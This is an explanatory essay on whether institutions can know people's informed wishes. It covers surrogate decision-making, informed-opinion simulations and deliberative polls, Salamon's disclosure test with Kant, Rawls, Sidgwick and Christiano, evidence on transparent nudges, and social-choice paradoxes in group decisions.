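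Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study outside medicine that used two-hour interviews to build simulations of about 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why such figures can mislead. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ruth's answer is 75. A model that predicts 60 for everyone misses Ruth's answer by only 15 points and comes even closer for most other people, though it uses no information specific to any of them. Testing whether a model captures anything particular to Ruth requires checking whether it predicts the 15-point difference between her answer and the average.

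Ahn and colleagues tested language models' predictions of individuals' answers on four public datasets. The predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average answer. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

People are somewhat inconsistent, so no model could predict all of these differences. To find out how much was predictable, the researchers used a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation persisted. Most of that was particular to a person and a question, like one person's fondness for jazz, rather than a general tendency such as giving high answers to everything. The language model predicted about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted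 58% of it.

Giving the models richer descriptions of each person helped a little, but they still missed most of what distinguishes one person from another. Training them further on people's earlier answers made them worse at telling individuals apart in both cases that could be checked.

None of these data were medical, and the model did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on others. A predictor trained on what a patient had written about illness and dying might therefore do better than these results suggest. But Marchegiani (2026) points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's messages contain real evidence of what she wanted, her family can read it in context. Without such evidence, the predictor will still produce a plausible answer, which at best reflects what similar people want.

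One of Earp and colleagues' own examples illustrates her point. They imagine a predictor that cites a 1990 email in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Once somebody has found the email, the prediction adds very little to it, though software could still help find it among thirty years of correspondence.

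Earp and colleagues also discuss a way to avoid most of these problems. A predictor could draft a person's advance directive while she is still well, and she could then correct and approve it. The draft's accuracy would matter much less, because the final document would contain her own answers.

### Deciding with someone else's values

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes a different response to surrogates' poor accuracy: changing the question they ask. Surrogates now ask what the patient would decide. Under the proposed standard, they would use their own reasoning to ask what they would decide if they held the patient's values.

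The proposal is partly a response to an argument by Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morton Nielsen, who think the usual question has no definite answer because it doesn't specify which version of the patient to imagine. She might have decided one way in her prime and another way last month, when she was tired and frightened. An ideal version of her might decide differently again, but that person never existed, so it is hard to see how following the ideal version's decision would respect the patient's autonomy.

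The paper's example is Phil, a retired philosopher who has lived for his family and the life of the mind. Late in life he develops panic attacks and begins to avoid difficult decisions. A stroke then leaves him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted his doctors to switch off the respirator, while the anxious Phil might have been unable to face the question, which would leave him on it. Under the mixed standard, his daughter imagines caring about what he cared about and uses her own judgment, so she doesn't have to choose between the two. She decides to stop the treatment.

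This is plausible because people's values are usually easier to know than what they would decide. Phil's daughter has never seen him choose whether to stay on a respirator, but she has watched him put his family first for forty years, so she can apply a standard based on his values. Values also tend to change more slowly than preferences.

The paper acknowledges that we don't know whether it would produce more accurate decisions, and there is some reason to doubt it. If surrogates go wrong partly because their attitudes to risk differ from the patient's, telling them to use their own judgment allows that error to continue. The cautious husband, for example, could adopt all his wife's values and still refuse the operation.

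The paper limits the standard to patients who can't decide, and says that using it for people who can would be "a step too far". An institution should observe the same limit. An instructor who knows what a student values still doesn't know how the student would weigh those values in a particular decision, and the student is there to weigh them herself.

### What a better-informed public would think

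Political scientists face a similar problem on a much larger scale, because many voters know little about the policies they are asked about and nobody can teach all of them. One solution is to estimate statistically what the public would think if everyone were as well informed as the best-informed citizens. Larry Bartels did this for votes in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus did it for policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003).

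Both used surveys that recorded people's opinions or votes, their personal characteristics and some measure of how much they knew about politics. In simplified form, the method fits an equation like this one:

P(support) = F(a + bK + Σⱼ cⱼDⱼ + Σⱼ dⱼKDⱼ)

K is a person's political knowledge, and each Dⱼ is a characteristic such as age, income or religion. F is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last group of terms matters most because it allows knowledge to affect different people differently. For example, learning about a tax might make poor people more favorable to it and rich people less so. The researcher then sets K to its highest value for everyone, leaves the other characteristics unchanged, and calculates the average support, which is the simulated opinion of an informed public.

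Suppose 40% of the least informed low-income women support the tax, compared with 60% of the best informed. The simulation gives a poorly informed woman in this group a 60% chance of supporting it.

Bartels estimated that in six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, the average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors canceled out, but presidents running for re-election still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better. Althaus found that informed opinion on policy was often fairly close to actual opinion, though on some questions the majority changed sides.

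The method assumes that if uninformed people learned more, they would come to think like the informed people who resemble them. This may be false, because people who follow politics closely have chosen to, and they may differ from their neighbors in temperament as well as in knowledge. Ruth's tutors make the same assumption if they predict her future tastes from students who went on to study chemistry for a year, but those students may have liked it more to begin with. For any particular person, the simulation also gives only a probability, such as a 60% chance that someone like her would support the tax.

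James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, avoids the assumption by actually informing people. In his *deliberative polls*, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and receives balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a few days discussing the issues in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the same questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without taking part in between, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

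One of the best-known polls, America in One Room, brought just over 500 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Some opinions changed a lot. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to like each other more. At a 2023 gathering in Philadelphia, Republican support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions rose from 35% to 58%.

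A deliberative poll comes closer to measuring informed wishes than the other methods, because participants have heard the facts and can say what they now want. But they have also spent several days in unusually polite company with people they would never normally meet, and the results don't show how much of the change in their views came from the facts and how much from the company. For Yudkowsky, the influence of the company would be a strength, since he wanted to know what people would think if they "had grown up farther together". An institution that only wants to correct mistakes of fact should be more careful. The result also depends on how fairly the organizers choose the briefing materials.

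### What the percentages measure

The medical studies score a prediction as correct if it matches what the patient said, which may differ from what she would say if she were well informed. For example, a man may ask for resuscitation because he thinks it nearly always works. If his surrogate predicts what he would choose after hearing the survival rates, that prediction may be scored as wrong.

The figures of around 70% therefore don't measure how accurately anyone can identify an *informed* wish. That accuracy could be higher if informed people mostly agree with one another and are easy to predict, or lower because the predictor has to guess both what the person values and how new facts would affect her choice. Philosophical doubts about whether she has a single informed wish also make this accuracy harder to define.

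An institution can get better evidence by borrowing Fishkin's design. It could ask some new students what they want, give them the relevant facts, and ask again. It would also need to ask a similar group twice without giving them the facts, because some people change their answers anyway. If giving students the facts changes very few requests, requests are already a good guide to informed wishes in that institution. If it leads many students to change their requests in the same direction, the staff should be giving those facts to everyone.

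### When a guess should replace a request

Suppose an institution offers people a choice of two programs. People's requests match their informed wishes 85% of the time, and the staff's own guesses match them 70% of the time. Suppose also that the guesses are independent of the requests, so staff are no more or less likely to be right about people who have made a mistake. Out of 1,000 people, the results would be:

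| | Staff guess correctly | Staff guess wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Request matches the informed wish | 595 | 255 |
| Request does not match it | 105 | 45 |

The staff disagree with 360 people. The staff are right in 105 of these cases, or about 29%, and the person is right in the other 255. If the staff override every request they disagree with, the number of people who get what they would want on learning the facts falls from 850 to 700.

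Staff override people only when they disagree with them, and since people are usually right about what they want, a disagreement is itself evidence that the staff have made a mistake. Staff who are right 70% of the time therefore have some reason to trust themselves in general, but less when they disagree with the person they are serving.

In general, if requests are right with probability *r* and guesses with probability *g*, then in cases of disagreement the guess is right with probability

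g(1 − r) / [g(1 − r) + r(1 − g)]

This is more than half only if *g* is greater than *r*. The 29% figure assumes that the guesses are independent of the requests, but the conclusion does not. Cases where both are right count equally towards *g* and *r*, so any difference between *g* and *r* comes from cases where only one is right. Overriding people therefore gives more of them what they would want only if the guesses are more accurate than the requests.

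These averages can hide cases in which staff do know better. Fred's helper has seen the diamond in box B, so his guess is almost certainly right and Fred's request almost certainly wrong. Staff could reasonably say they would override people only in cases like that, but they would need evidence that they are more accurate in those cases. Their own confidence is poor evidence, since talking with patients seems to make surrogates surer but not more accurate. Even when staff would guess more accurately, an adult who can answer still has the final say over her own life.

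When staff disagree with someone, they can explain their view to her. Suppose they do this with all 360 people, and two thirds of the 105 who had made a mistake change their minds, as do 5% of the 255 who were right. This corrects about 70 mistakes and introduces about 13, so around 907 out of 1,000 people now get what they would want if informed, more than if staff had followed either the original requests or the guesses.

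Talking helps in this example only because the people who were wrong are much more likely to change their minds than the people who were right. If the staff are simply persuasive and half of each group gives in, about 53 people gain and 128 lose, which is a worse result than if the staff had said nothing.

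## Testing a practice by supposing that everyone knows how it works

Staff who get their way through persuasion alone might not want students to know how they do it. An institution can look for this reluctance to check itself without estimating anyone's informed wishes. The last two parts of Salamon's standard test whether a practice could continue if everyone knew how it worked, and whether good people with varied views would stably want to take part.

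### How to run the disclosure test

1. Write down the practice and the real reason for it, in the words staff would use among themselves.
2. Imagine that every participant has read this before enrolling.
3. Ask whether the practice would still work.
4. Ask whether the participants would still come.

The third step is the test as Salamon states it. The fourth comes from the last part of her standard and catches practices that would work well even on people who would rather not have come.

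The real reason for a practice can be hard to write down because there are often two. Suppose the staff of a workshop collect everyone's phone at the door. This helps people concentrate, but it stops participants who have doubts from looking things up or messaging a friend, and some of the staff may like that. They should write down both reasons and run the test on the one they would be less willing to publish.

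*False scarcity* fails this test. A course has twenty places left, but its website says there are three, because people book faster when they think a course is filling up. Nobody who knew that reason would hurry. If there really are three places left, the same message passes. The test also rules out a version that a rule against lying would allow, in which the staff release places three at a time so that "three places left" is always true of the current batch. People who knew why the staff did this still wouldn't hurry.

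An *undisclosed recruiting aim* is a less obvious case. Suppose a charity runs free weekend courses in public speaking, mainly to find people who will campaign for it. The teaching would be just as good if everyone knew this, and some participants would be happy to campaign. But others would stay away, and the charity hides its aim so that they will enroll. Recruiting can therefore pass the test, but hiding it fails. The charity can fix this by stating the aim on the enrollment page and accepting a smaller class.

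CFAR's supporters discussed the same choice in the comments on Salamon's post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. One described CFAR's role in the community as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (x-risk means threats to humanity's survival) and worried that an open focus on AI would attract fewer people. Another thought this was fine if the people who did come were more relevant to AI safety. A third had held back donations for years because CFAR seemed biased towards certain causes, and now refused to give "even 1 cent". CFAR lost this donor by being open, but the donor would not have wanted to give it that money.

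An organization that hopes to attract people who are wary of AI has a reasonable argument for actually being neutral. If it claimed to be neutral on its website but wasn't, it would be relying on those people not to find out.

An *unannounced fire drill* can pass this test. Pupils and parents can know that the school holds surprise drills every term, and why, and the drills still work. Hardly anyone would change schools over them. The school does have to keep the timing of each drill secret, because pupils who knew that Tuesday's 10:40 alarm was a drill would stroll out, and the head teacher would learn little about how they would behave in a fire.

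A *sealed exam paper* is similar. The examiners can't show Ruth the chemistry questions in advance, but they can explain to her that candidates would otherwise memorize the answers. Ruth might like a private look at the paper, but she would not want to sit an exam whose questions everyone had seen, because a college could then learn nothing about her from her grade.

In both cases, disclosing the instance would ruin it, but disclosing the general policy does no harm. So only the policy has to pass the test. Otherwise the test would rule out surprise parties and any lesson in which a teacher lets students struggle with a problem before giving them the answer.

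Staff can easily abuse this allowance by describing the policy vaguely. "We sometimes withhold information to help people learn" would pass the test, yet it covers almost any trick. The description has to be specific enough for a participant to know what kind of thing might happen to her, and to refuse it. It also helps to ask whether staff could explain what they did as soon as it is over. After a drill, the head teacher tells everyone in the yard that it was a drill. Staff who had seated a hesitant student among enthusiasts to sway her would probably not tell her so afterwards.

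### Kant, Rawls and the case for secrecy

Immanuel Kant proposed a test like this in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle the person is acting on, is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if revealing my maxim would defeat my purpose because everyone would then resist me, my plan must threaten them unjustly.

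Kant applies the test to a state that plans to attack a growing neighbor before it becomes dangerous. If the state announced this plan, the neighbor would strike first or find allies, and the plan would fail. He also applies the test to rebellion. People founding a state can't announce that they will overthrow its ruler whenever they think he deserves it, since he would then have no real authority. A ruler can announce that he will punish rebels, and the threat works better when people know about it. Kant concludes that rebellion is wrong even against a tyrant.

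Many readers will find that conclusion hard to accept. People plotting against a tyrant need secrecy because he would kill them, which doesn't show that they are in the wrong. The test is better suited to judging how an institution treats its participants, because the institution usually has the power. If a student hides her doubts from an overbearing instructor, her secrecy doesn't show that she is doing anything wrong.

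Kant said that the publicity test can show that a principle is unjust but not that it is just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide what he is doing. The only clinic in a remote town could put up a sign saying that patients will wait six hours because the staff prefer long lunches, and patients would still come.

Kant added a second, positive principle that maxims that *need* publicity to achieve their purpose agree with both right and politics. A complaints procedure, for example, needs publicity because it is useless if nobody has heard of it.

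John Rawls required more than Kant. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the people choosing principles for their society assume that everyone will know the principles and know that everyone else accepts them. One person can apply Kant's test alone, and the same is true of Salamon's, since she only asks what would happen "if the algorithm behind it were known". Staff could decide in a closed meeting that their practice passes and never tell anyone. But they may be wrong about how people would react. If the practice works as well when people know about it, staff usually lose little by publishing the reason for it, and publishing lets them find out whether they were right.

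Rawls also connected publicity with stability. He wanted people who live under just institutions and understand them to develop a desire to support them. If people support an arrangement only because they misunderstand it, it could lose their support whenever somebody explains it.

The best-known defense of secrecy comes from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who believed that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argues that an exception to a moral rule may do good if a few people make it quietly and harm if everyone hears about it. For example, a doctor's comforting lie may help a frightened patient, but only because patients believe that doctors tell the truth. If doctors defended such lies in public, nobody would find their reassurance comforting. Sidgwick accepts that it may be right to do, and to recommend in private,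 what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He also accepts the awkward consequence that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. An enlightened few know the true reasons for the rules, while everyone else just follows them. Williams thought this showed an indifference to social openness. He also doubted that one person could keep the practical and theoretical outlooks apart. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake in daily life, but regards that attitude as a useful device when theorizing, would find it hard to keep either view from affecting the other.

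A follower of Sidgwick could answer that openness is one good among others and that an occasional secret does enough good to justify the loss of openness. I think this answer is much weaker for an institution than for a lone doctor. An institution has to teach its secret exceptions to every new member of staff, any of whom may leave and talk about them. Its staff must also judge themselves wise enough to make exceptions and the people they serve not wise enough to hear about them. And an institution that has promised to treat people as they would wish can't justify a secret practice by its benefits, because it promised to be guided by their wishes.

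### Christiano's version

A month before Salamon's post, Paul Christiano (2016), an AI safety researcher, suggested a related rule in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He chooses actions by their consequences, but when he imagines picking an option, he pretends that picking it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it.

Suppose you have told him a secret and he is considering passing it on. Under his rule, he considers what would have happened if you had known he would do so. You probably wouldn't have told him, and he usually expects that loss to outweigh whatever he might gain by sharing the secret now. He decides as if he didn't yet know whether you would tell him, even though you already have.

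A workshop illustrates the fourth step of the disclosure test. By the time staff are running it, the participants have already enrolled, and the staff can't change that. The staff should still choose as though the participants' decision to come depended on the staff's choice.

Christiano defends the rule even though other people's expectations of him don't really depend on what he secretly decides later. He says they depend on things such as his past behavior, his reputation, how people like him behave, and others' attempts to read his character. These are all connected with how he actually decides, and together they account for everything others expect from him. If he pretends that his choice directly reveals his character, he will therefore make roughly the same decisions as if he tracked each connection separately.

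He also considers cases in which nobody is likely to find out. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of noticing Bob's bad behavior in one situation and a 5% chance in another. If she wants to discourage him equally in both, she has to react ten times more strongly when she catches him in the second, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 × 1. She will also have seen far fewer cases of the second kind, so each one affects her opinion more. People tend to treat cheating as especially revealing when the cheater expected to get away with it. An institution that hides something well should likewise expect a worse reaction if it comes out.

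Christiano's rule is more permissive than Salamon's, which, as worded, makes no exception however useful a practice is. He weighs the effects of disclosure together with a practice's other effects, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm from disclosure. He says that he doesn't always keep his word, and that he would probably lie if even declining to answer a question would reveal something he wanted to keep private.

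One critic replied that people trust those who follow ordinary ideas of integrity, and that an unusual definition could make others suspicious. Friends say "I'll be there for you whatever happens", and someone who listed the exceptions would seem cold. Christiano answered that the promise is straightforward if you mean what your friend will take you to mean. The same applies to an institution's enrollment page. Staff don't have to list every consideration behind every session, but they shouldn't rely on readers misunderstanding the page.

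About six years later, he still broadly endorsed the post but had less conviction about the whole subject. He no longer thought that such principles had to be justified by their consequences alone, and he had become more reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him.

### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

The disclosure test requires predicting how people would behave if they knew what staff were doing. Researchers have checked this for defaults, a common form of nudge. A *default* is the option people get if they do nothing. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, most of them would fail the test.

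Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with imaginary advance directives in *Warning* (2015). They recruited alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, about 50 years old on average. Each participant received a form with answers already checked for five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers chose at random whether these answers favored prolonging life or relieving pain. They told some participants about the defaults before the first form and the others after it. Both groups then completed a second form with nothing checked.

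The figures below are averages across the five treatments.

| When participants chose | Chose comfort after a comfort default | Chose comfort after a life-prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone told them about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After hearing about it, on the form with the default | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| After hearing about it later, on a blank second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

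The defaults still worked when people were warned in advance, but apparently less well. The effect was statistically significant for dialysis and for the average, but not for any of the other four treatments separately. Taken literally, Salamon's wording would rule out even this default, because part of its effect seems to depend on people not knowing about it.

The remaining 10 points are also a concern, because these participants knew that the researchers had assigned the defaults at random and that other people had received the opposite one. Their answers about how they wanted to die still depended partly on which form they got. They may have had no settled preference, or they may not have known how to correct for the default's influence. A practice can keep working after people learn about it either because they approve of it or because they can't resist it. Staff who want to know what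 a patient prefers would do better to give her a blank form.

No default affected participants' overall goal. In every group, more than three quarters said they wanted comfort rather than a longer life. Defaults apparently have less influence on questions that people have already settled.

The advance directives were hypothetical, so Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*. In the study's first version, from 2016, they gave each of 214 students in Rotterdam €10 and asked how much they would give to a climate fund. A control group typed in an amount. The other four groups saw one button for giving the default of €8 and another for choosing a different amount. The first of these groups saw no explanation, the second read that the default might influence their decision, the third read that its purpose was to encourage higher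 contributions, and the fourth read both statements.

The researchers expected a warning about influence to annoy people and reduce their contributions. Students gave €2.63 on average across all five groups, and only about 12% gave exactly €8. The default raised contributions. The groups that saw it did not differ significantly from one another, although the results for the warning about influence alone were somewhat inconclusive. In the final version, published in 2018, none of the three messages significantly changed the default's effect.

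*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in all. Disclosed nudges had a larger effect than hidden ones on people's actual choices, by 0.12 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This difference is small and may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to around zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. Among the studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed nudges did no better than hidden ones.

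Disclosure doesn't seem to make nudges much weaker on average, which still counts against Bovens. But about 88% of the results concerned defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a five-day workshop or a conversation with a trusted teacher.

It is also unclear whether participants knew what the researchers had told them. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that in several studies, about half of the participants or fewer correctly answered simple questions about the disclosure. In one pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without help, and a message pointing it out raised that share only to almost 60%. An institution therefore can't claim that a practice survives disclosure just because it mentioned the practice in an enrollment form.

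Many of the studies also asked people for a favor, such as answering extra questions without pay. Some disclosures told them that accepting the default would help the researchers. Participants who depend on researchers for approval and payment might well have read this as an instruction. Students could react the same way to an instructor they want to please, so their compliance after a disclosure doesn't show they are content with the practice.

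Disclosure did reduce the effect of a few nudges. In an experiment that Michaelsen describes, the share of participants giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default. *To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) reports that information about what others did influenced participants less when they knew it was meant to steer them towards a riskier lottery. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on whether the nudge fits what people already value. If so, disclosing a nudge would be a useful way to find out whether it fits.

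Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz argue that a nudge the government keeps hidden is illegitimate if it would stop working once people understood it. This is close to Salamon's test. They also say that people who keep following a nudge after it is disclosed show that they don't object to the choice, but the advance directives make that inference doubtful.

The timing of disclosure matters too. In *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, people opted out of a default less often when the person using it told them about it than when they imagined discovering it themselves. Michaelsen also cites two experiments in which people thought worse of whoever had nudged them if they learned of the nudge only afterwards. Staff should therefore explain a practice before they use it, without waiting to be asked.

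### When a warning makes advice worse

The charity with the public speaking course could pass the disclosure test by announcing that it wants recruits, and it might then treat its students worse than before.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found a similar effect in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. In some cases, the researchers told participants that their adviser would profit from a high estimate.

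Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave more inflated figures than advisers whose conflict remained hidden. They may have exaggerated to offset the skepticism they expected, or because they felt free to do so once the estimators had been warned. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse than those of people who weren't told of the conflict.

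Estimating the coins in a jar differs greatly from giving career advice, but an instructor could easily think, "They know we want recruits, so I can make my case as strongly as I like." He should write this reasoning down and test it too. His approach relies on students not discounting his advice enough, and it would work less well if they knew they were making that mistake. The charity can also refer students who are considering joining to someone who gains nothing from their decision.

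### Whether people would still want to take part

To apply the last part of Salamon's standard, staff can imagine describing the program truthfully to several people with different views. For the charity's course, they might choose a supporter, an opponent, someone who has never heard of the cause, and someone who only wants to give a good speech at a wedding. Staff can then ask whether each person would want to come, and whether they would feel the same halfway through and a few months later.

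People's later answers show whether their wish was *stable*, especially once they have talked to friends who weren't there. But if they refused beforehand, being glad afterwards can't make up for that, as with the graduates whose career aims changed.

Staff can also ask real people. They should include those who decided not to enroll or left early, because a survey of only the people who finished will miss most of the objections. One reader of Salamon's post had attended a minicamp in 2011 and hoped that clear thinking would produce "rationalist mayors" and "rationalist DJs". Five years later, the reader believed that such training could make young engineers happier and perhaps 10–20% more productive, but was very disappointed that it had not done more. This complaint is about results and doesn't show that the staff treated anyone badly, but they would still want to hear it, because future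 applicants may arrive with the same hopes and should know how things turned out.

A practice that produces lasting satisfaction still needs to pass the disclosure test. Suppose that staff give every participant the same flattering personality profile and say it is based on their individual answers. People of all views might enjoy this for years and recommend the course to their friends. Staff who checked only for lasting satisfaction would approve the profile, but it would stop working as soon as participants compared copies.

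### Harmful practices that pass both tests

People sometimes knowingly accept things that are bad for them. A workshop might run sessions until two in the morning and say in its advertising that it does this because tired people talk more freely. Ambitious applicants with all sorts of views might see this as a sign of seriousness and attend. They would talk more freely, as intended, and many would defend the late nights long afterwards, even if they had slept badly for weeks and made poor decisions. Staff would still need to ask whether the sessions were doing harm, because the applicants' consent wouldn't settle that question.

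Others, like the patients at the remote clinic, accept a practice because they have nowhere better to go. Their willingness to come shows only that they prefer bad treatment to none. Staff could ask whether people would still choose the program if a similar one without the practice were available at the same price.

Both tests also concern only the people who take part. A course that teaches sales staff how to mislead customers could be fully open with its students, and they might be delighted with it, but nobody would have asked the customers, because they are not enrolled. The institution's staff can include the customers by imagining that they have also read the reasons for each lesson.

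Finally, staff could still dismiss their critics as not being "good people". They can reduce this risk by deciding who counts as good before they hear anyone's opinion of the program, and by judging people on how they treat others rather than on whether they share the staff's aims. Someone who keeps promises and treats opponents fairly should count even if she thinks the whole program is a mistake. Letting someone outside the institution choose whom to ask would be better still, since staff may sincerely believe that the most thoughtful people they know are the ones who agree with them.

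## Applying the standard to a group that disagrees

People with different views may all be glad to attend a workshop but want different things once they arrive. Salamon promised to cooperate with "each" student's extrapolated volition. Staff can do this for one student by giving her the facts and listening to her answer, but they can't always do it for 25 students who share a teacher, a timetable and a room. If some want to work in silence and the rest want to talk, somebody won't get the treatment she would want, however well the staff understand everyone.

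Extrapolation doesn't include a method for handling disagreement within a group. The improvements listed in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, such as knowing more facts, are all changes to one person. They may bring people closer to agreement, since some disagreements rest on mistakes, but someone who loves silence may still love it after learning more.

The problem arises only for things people have to share, since 25 people can eat 25 different lunches. For shared things, the obvious policies are to follow the majority or to do whatever everyone agrees on. The next three examples, each about an invented group of 25, show how these policies can go wrong.

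### When majorities go round in a circle

The group has one free day and one room. Option A is a day of lectures, B is practice in pairs, and C is an open discussion.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A (lectures) | B (practice) | C (discussion) |
| 8 | B (practice) | C (discussion) | A (lectures) |
| 7 | C (discussion) | A (lectures) | B (practice) |

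The staff put the options to the vote two at a time. A beats B by 17 to 8, B beats C by 18 to 7, and C beats A by 15 to 10. Whichever option the staff choose, a majority would prefer another. Although each person's own ranking is consistent, combining the rankings produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this possibility in the 18th century.

An instructor who knows the rankings can get any result he likes by choosing the order of the votes, and he could truthfully tell the participants that they had voted for it. If the group first votes between lectures and practice, lectures win and then lose to discussion. Starting with practice against discussion leads to lectures, and starting with lectures against discussion leads to practice.

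The staff could instead give each person's first choice two points and her second choice one. Lectures then get 27 points, practice 26 and discussion 22. But if practice in pairs turns out to be impossible that day, 15 of the 25 people would choose discussion over lectures, even though nobody has changed her mind about either. The group's apparent preference for lectures over discussion depended on counting an option that wasn't available.

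The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that a cleverer method can't avoid all such problems. With three or more options, we might want a method of combining rankings to do the following:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a group ranking without circles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
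- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all of these conditions. Voting on pairs breaks the first, the points system breaks the third, and always following the same participant breaks the last.

The theorem doesn't show that every method is equally bad, and it leaves out how much people care about each option. But when staff say "we did what the group wanted", the result may partly reflect their own choice of method. Extrapolation may not help either, because the 25 people could already know everything relevant about lectures, practice and discussion and still have these rankings.

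### When the group accepts the reasons but not the conclusion

The staff are now considering an exercise in which participants criticize one another's career plans in front of everybody. Seventeen of the 25 think it works, and 17 think that if it did work, the benefits would justify the risk of upsetting someone. Only nine people think both. If the staff ask the two questions separately, they get a clear majority each time and may conclude that the group wants the exercise, but 16 people say no when asked directly whether to hold it.

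List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) discusses a similar problem in courts. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and breached it. Two judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, but only one thinks both. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two issues separately and wins if it votes on liability directly.

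In their workplace example, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard would be effective, and two think they could bear losing the raise. But each employee rejects a different one of these points, so all three vote against buying the guard. If the company followed the majority on each point, it would withhold everyone's raise to buy a guard that nobody voted for.

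List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They assume that each individual has a view on every proposition, doesn't contradict herself, and accepts whatever follows from her views. No procedure can give the group a set of views with these qualities for every combination of individual views while treating all the people alike and all the propositions alike. A companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, explains that Arrow's theorem does not apply straightforwardly to connected propositions, so the problem needed its own theorem.

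A group that votes on *k* propositions can avoid contradicting itself by requiring more than a bare majority, and accepting only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. Here *k* is 3, because the group is voting on whether the exercise works, whether it is worth its risk, and whether both are true. Each reason has 17 supporters, or 68% of the group, just over the required two thirds. The 16 people who reject the conclusion make up only 64%, so the group officially has no view on it and hasn't decided whether to hold the exercise. If the staff draw the conclusion themselves from the two reasons that passed, they will hold an exercise that only nine people support.

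A court may have good grounds for voting on the reasons separately, because it has to justify its decision by the law. Workshop staff should care more about the answer to the whole question. Someone who thinks the exercise works but isn't worth the risk doesn't want to do it, even though she agrees with half of the argument.

The separate answers are still useful because they show the staff what information might help. If good evidence convinces everybody that the exercise works, the 17 people who think it worth the risk will want it. If the evidence convinces everybody that it doesn't work, nobody will. Either way, the group stops contradicting itself. In the first case, though, eight people still don't want to do it, and the staff have to decide how to treat them.

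### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

It may seem safe to go ahead when nobody objects. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that it often isn't, because people can want the same thing for reasons that conflict. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity*. (The Pareto principle is the rule that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do.)

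Suppose the 25 participants are teachers. Thirteen want schools to abolish homework and twelve want to keep it. The staff suggest a public debate with a guest judge. Let E be the event that the judge sides with abolition. Each person on the winning side gains 10 points on a well-being scale, and each person on the losing side loses 20, because losing in public hurts more than winning pleases. Nadia opposes homework and Omar supports it.

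| | Probability given to E | Result if E happens | Result if E doesn't happen | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.8 | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 |
| Omar | 0.2 | −20 | +10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 |

Nadia and Omar both want the debate because each expects to win. But whatever the judge decides, one of them gains 10 points and the other loses 20, so their expected total is −10 under any probability they might share. If the other teachers resemble them, all 25 will vote for the debate, and together they will lose 110 points if the judge favors abolition and 140 if not.

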